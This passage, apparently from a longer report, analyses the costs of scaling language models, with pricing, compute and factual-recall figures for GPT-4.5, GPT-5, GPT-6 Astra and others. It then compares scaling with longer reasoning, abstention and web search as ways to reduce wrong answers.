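A full-size training run costs so much that developers such as Microsoft test new designs on small models first. The developer pays for training once, then pays for more computing power each time the model answers. Training on more data raises only the training cost, because the model stays the same size. Adding parameters usually raises both costs, because a model uses its parameters on every token it reads or writes.

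The more a model is used, the less its training adds to the cost of each answer. If a model cost $200 million to train and gave a billion answers, training would add 20 cents to the cost of each one. Over 100 billion answers, it would add 0.2 cents. The cost of running the model for each answer doesn't shrink in this way, so it often determines whether a very large model is worth offering.

### What customers paid for GPT-4.5

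OpenAI charges by the token for requests sent through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. Interconnects lists these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Release | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (standard version) | March 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 | $30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $2.50 | $10 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 |

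OpenAI charged 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o on input tokens, and 15 times as much on output tokens. Its prices include a profit margin and it doesn't publish what its models cost to run, so the difference in running costs could be larger or smaller. The original GPT-4 was also expensive, at $60 per million input tokens and $120 per million output tokens for the version that accepted longer documents. Lambert expected GPT-4.5's price to fall as GPT-4's had.

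Suppose a customer sends 1,000 SimpleQA questions, with 50 tokens in each question and 50 in each answer. OpenAI would have charged about $0.63 for GPT-4o and $11.25 for GPT-4.5. Given the 24-point difference in accuracy, GPT-4.5 would answer about 243 more questions correctly, at a cost of roughly 4 cents for each extra correct answer, which many customers would pay.

But most requests are not quiz questions. Summarizing a 10,000-token contract in 500 tokens would have cost 3 cents with GPT-4o and about 83 cents with GPT-4.5. The contract already contains the relevant facts, so most of the extra money would pay for stored knowledge that the task hardly uses.

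In April 2025, less than two months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July. According to ITdaily's *OpenAI wants to remove largest AI model GPT-4.5 from API*, OpenAI's reason was that a new model, GPT-4.1, matched or beat it on many important abilities and was much cheaper and faster. Engadget's *OpenAI is phasing out GPT-4.5 for developers* reports that OpenAI said GPT-4.1 cost 26% less than even GPT-4o for a typical request. Paying ChatGPT customers could still use GPT-4.5.

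Those abilities probably did not include recalling facts. In early 2026 results from Jackson and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 24% on AA-Omniscience, and two versions of GPT-4o had 20% and 24%. They give no score for GPT-4.5, but customers who moved from it to GPT-4.1 probably lost much of GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o in recalling facts. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, one customer complained that GPT-4.5 was far better and worth paying more for.

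### Why each further gain costs more

Recall grows roughly with the logarithm of a model's size. This means that each equal step in accuracy requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same amount. Three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models show the pattern in the AA-Omniscience results from early 2026. The last column follows from the other two measures:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Wrong-answer rate |
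|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13% | 80% | 70% |
| 27 billion | 21% | 80% | 63% |
| 397 billion | 31% | 89% | 61% |

The first step up adds 23 billion parameters and gains 8 points of accuracy. The second adds 370 billion and gains 10. Over the whole range, accuracy rises by about 9.3 points for every tenfold increase in size. Gaining 10 points therefore means multiplying the parameters by:

10^(10/9.3) ≈ 12

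Suppose a dense model cost $20 million to train. With the same amount of training data, a model 10 points better would cost about $240 million, and improving it by another 10 points would raise the cost to $2.9 billion. If the developer also increased the data in proportion to the parameters, in line with the Chinchilla results, each 10-point gain would multiply the compute by 144 (12 × 12). The first gain would then raise the cost to $2.9 billion and the second to more than $400 billion.

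Developers can reduce the cost of scaling. The largest Qwen3.5 model is a mixture of experts that uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 27-billion-parameter model uses. Each token therefore takes less arithmetic, although the computers running the model still need enough memory for all its parameters. Better training data can also raise accuracy without a larger model, and better chips make computation cheaper. These savings lower the price of each step, but later steps still cost more than earlier ones.

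Scaling is even less efficient at reducing false statements. The largest model in the table is about 100 times the size of the 4-billion-parameter one, but its wrong-answer rate is only 9 points lower because it guesses more often.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, estimates training compute from public evidence because developers rarely disclose it.

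According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made additional post-training far more effective. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million.

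These figures are rough. The tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The $200 million is meant to represent GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimates in a footnote that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, and expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but the experiments would have been slow and expensive, and OpenAI may not have had enough good training problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in programming and customers were waiting for GPT-5.

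Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, at the start of 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 arithmetic operations. Josh You thought this would require at least 200,000 GPUs, and Transformer calculates that it would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's supply for three months. OpenAI needed many of those chips to answer users' questions and run experiments.

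GPT-5 may not have been cheaper to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run cost less. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total compute, including experiments, was probably higher. It cites projections that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The tenfold saving also may not extend to factual recall. Reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer, as in mathematics or programming, and it can't supply a date that the model never learned. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, did well in mathematics but poorly on SimpleQA. xAI took the opposite approach with Grok 4. Transformer reports that xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller competitors. However, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience when that benchmark came out. Jackson and colleagues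 suggested in their announcement that the reason might be Grok 4's size and pretraining compute, since Elon Musk had said that it had 3 trillion parameters.

Epoch AI expected the shift away from pretraining to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending would grow from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, when post-training would cost as much as pretraining had. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but warned that shortages of good data could prevent this.

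### The large models of 2026

The forecast was right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it was the company's largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs of a much older type, according to a leak cited by Transformer. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for later models.

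Epoch AI, an outside group whose estimates Our World in Data publishes, estimates that Astra's training took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest estimate for any model in the database. That is close to the 10^27 that GPT-5 would have needed to continue the earlier trend. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so the ranking may leave out models trained with more compute. For example, none of the seven models with the highest estimates is from Anthropic, although its Claude Fable models have led on factual recall.

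The estimate covers all of Astra's training, so it doesn't show how much pretraining grew. In its announcement, OpenAI credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much compute went to each. You predicted that nobody would complete a pretraining run of 10^27 operations before 2027, and the Astra estimate is consistent with that.

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, less than a seventh of what it charged for GPT-4.5, and $50 per million output tokens, a third of GPT-4.5's price. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, so the lower prices could reflect better chips, a smaller model, fewer parameters used per token, or thinner margins.

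Astra costs less per token than GPT-4.5, but its answers can cost more because it reasons before it replies. For the 50-token quiz question above, a customer would have paid about 1.1 cents for GPT-4.5's direct answer. Astra's answer costs more than that once its reasoning and reply together exceed about 215 tokens.

The best scores for factual recall rose during the year. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis at one point listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57%. After Astra's release, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 first, with 67%. Astra was not among the three most accurate models, which all scored at least 65%, but it had the best net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), 44 to Fable's 43. It must therefore have answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly, compared with 24% for Fable. We would expect larger pretraining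 runs to produce gains like these, but without the models' sizes nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

### Longer reasoning

Developers can also reduce false statements by having a model reason for longer, search the web, or abstain more often. The AA-Omniscience results from early 2026 allow a comparison of reasoning and abstention with a hundredfold increase in size. The wrong-answer rates are again calculated from the accuracy and guessing rates:

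| Change | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5: 4 billion to 397 billion parameters | 13% to 31% | 70% to 61% |
| GPT-5: minimal to high reasoning | 28% to 41% | 62% to 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: no reasoning to maximum | 45% to 46% | 42% to 33% |
| Kimi K2.5: no reasoning to reasoning | 23% to 34% | 37% to 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% to 55% | 40% to 22% |

Reasoning had very different effects on the three models. GPT-5 answered many more questions correctly, perhaps because working through related facts helped it retrieve others. Claude Opus 4.6 recalled barely more but was better at withholding doubtful answers. Kimi K2.5's accuracy rose 11 points, but it also gave more wrong answers because it guessed more often.

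GPT-5 got most of the benefit from a small amount of reasoning. At low effort, its accuracy was already 37% and its wrong-answer rate 47%. Going from low to high effort added 3 points of accuracy and didn't reduce wrong answers. Going from medium effort to the highest setting raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 38% to 44%, but also raised its wrong-answer rate from 38% to 45%.

Unlike pretraining, reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Artificial Analysis measured this for GPT-6 Astra on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of professional work, programming, science and knowledge:

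| Reasoning effort | Score | Output tokens | Cost of output at $50 per million | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | $515 | 3.1 minutes |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | $910 | 6.6 minutes |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | $1,280 | 8.0 minutes |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 million | $2,715 | 19.2 minutes |

Reasoning also has diminishing returns. Raising reasoning effort from low to medium costs about $395 more and adds 9 points, while raising it from high to maximum costs about $1,435 more and adds 2. But a user can choose the effort for each question, whereas a larger model costs more to run even on easy questions.

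### Abstention

Getting a model to guess less can reduce wrong answers more than making it larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a guessing rate of 50%, down from 91% for Gemini 3 Pro, which cut its wrong answers by almost half. Google may have changed other things between the two versions, but greater knowledge can't explain the result, since accuracy fell slightly. In Qwen3.5, a hundredfold increase in size cut wrong answers by only about an eighth.

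Abstaining takes almost no compute, because "I don't know" is a short answer. But the developer has to pay for the training that teaches the model to abstain, and users sometimes get no answer when the model's guess would have been right.

Jackson and colleagues added up the cost of each model's input, reasoning and answers across AA-Omniscience. Models with better net scores generally cost more to run, but Claude 4.5 Haiku had a better net score than GPT-5 at high effort and Kimi K2 Thinking, both of which cost substantially more. Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5, so a customer who needs answers would still have reason to pay for the larger model. But if a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, as they are weighted in the net score, Haiku was the better buy.

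### Web search

Search can supply facts that no model has memorized, including those too recent or too rare to learn in pretraining. On *HalluHard*, search improved Claude Opus 4.5's answers to research questions more than any step up in model size did.

Even with search, the model's sources didn't support 30% of its claims, because a model can find a real source and still report it inaccurately. In long conversations, models also sometimes repeat incorrect references from their earlier replies, and a search for the latest question may not correct them.

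Search isn't always cheaper than a larger model either. Suppose it adds 10,000 tokens of web pages to a quiz question. Reading them would cost 2.5 cents at GPT-4o's launch price, more than twice the 1.1 cents for GPT-4.5's answer from memory. At these prices, GPT-4o with search is cheaper only if it reads fewer than about 4,250 tokens. OpenAI also charges a fee for each search, and the user has to wait for the results. Answering from memory can therefore be cheaper for facts that a large model knows reliably, but search is the better option for obscure facts, since the model would need to be many times larger to learn them.

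### What stored knowledge adds to the other methods

A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software). A model that has never learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on irrelevant pages. Asking the user what the letters mean would prevent the mistake, but the model must first notice that it might have misunderstood.

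Deciding when to search is a separate problem. Jackson and colleagues argue that a poorly calibrated model will use tools when it doesn't need them and fail to use them when it does. A model that assigns high confidence to a wrong founding date has no apparent reason to look it up. They therefore suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which store fewer facts but rarely guess, may work particularly well with search. Haiku would detect many of the gaps in its knowledge and could look up the answers.

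They also acknowledge disagreement about how much knowledge future models will need to store, citing Andrej Karpathy's idea of a "cognitive core", a small model that reasons well and looks up most facts. They think stored knowledge will matter until small models know enough and use tools well enough to handle real work. The MCP case is an illustration rather than a measurement, and AA-Omniscience doesn't allow search. A better test would give models of different sizes the same search tool and record how often each finds the right answer and at what cost.

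Scaling pretraining may also make the other methods work better. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, cites results from DeepSeek and later researchers showing that reinforcement learning for reasoning is more effective on larger models. If so, a developer who cuts pretraining to save money also gets less from each dollar spent on reinforcement learning.

A large model can also be useful for training smaller ones, even if customers don't use it directly. Lambert thought OpenAI had probably trained a later version of GPT-4o partly on output from GPT-4.5, which would have given a much cheaper model some of the larger one's strengths. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If he is right, GPT-4.5 was worth more to OpenAI than its price and short life in the API suggest. It would also be harder to compare models by training compute, because, as Epoch AI points out, it is unclear whether a small model's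 total should include the compute used to train the larger model it learned from.
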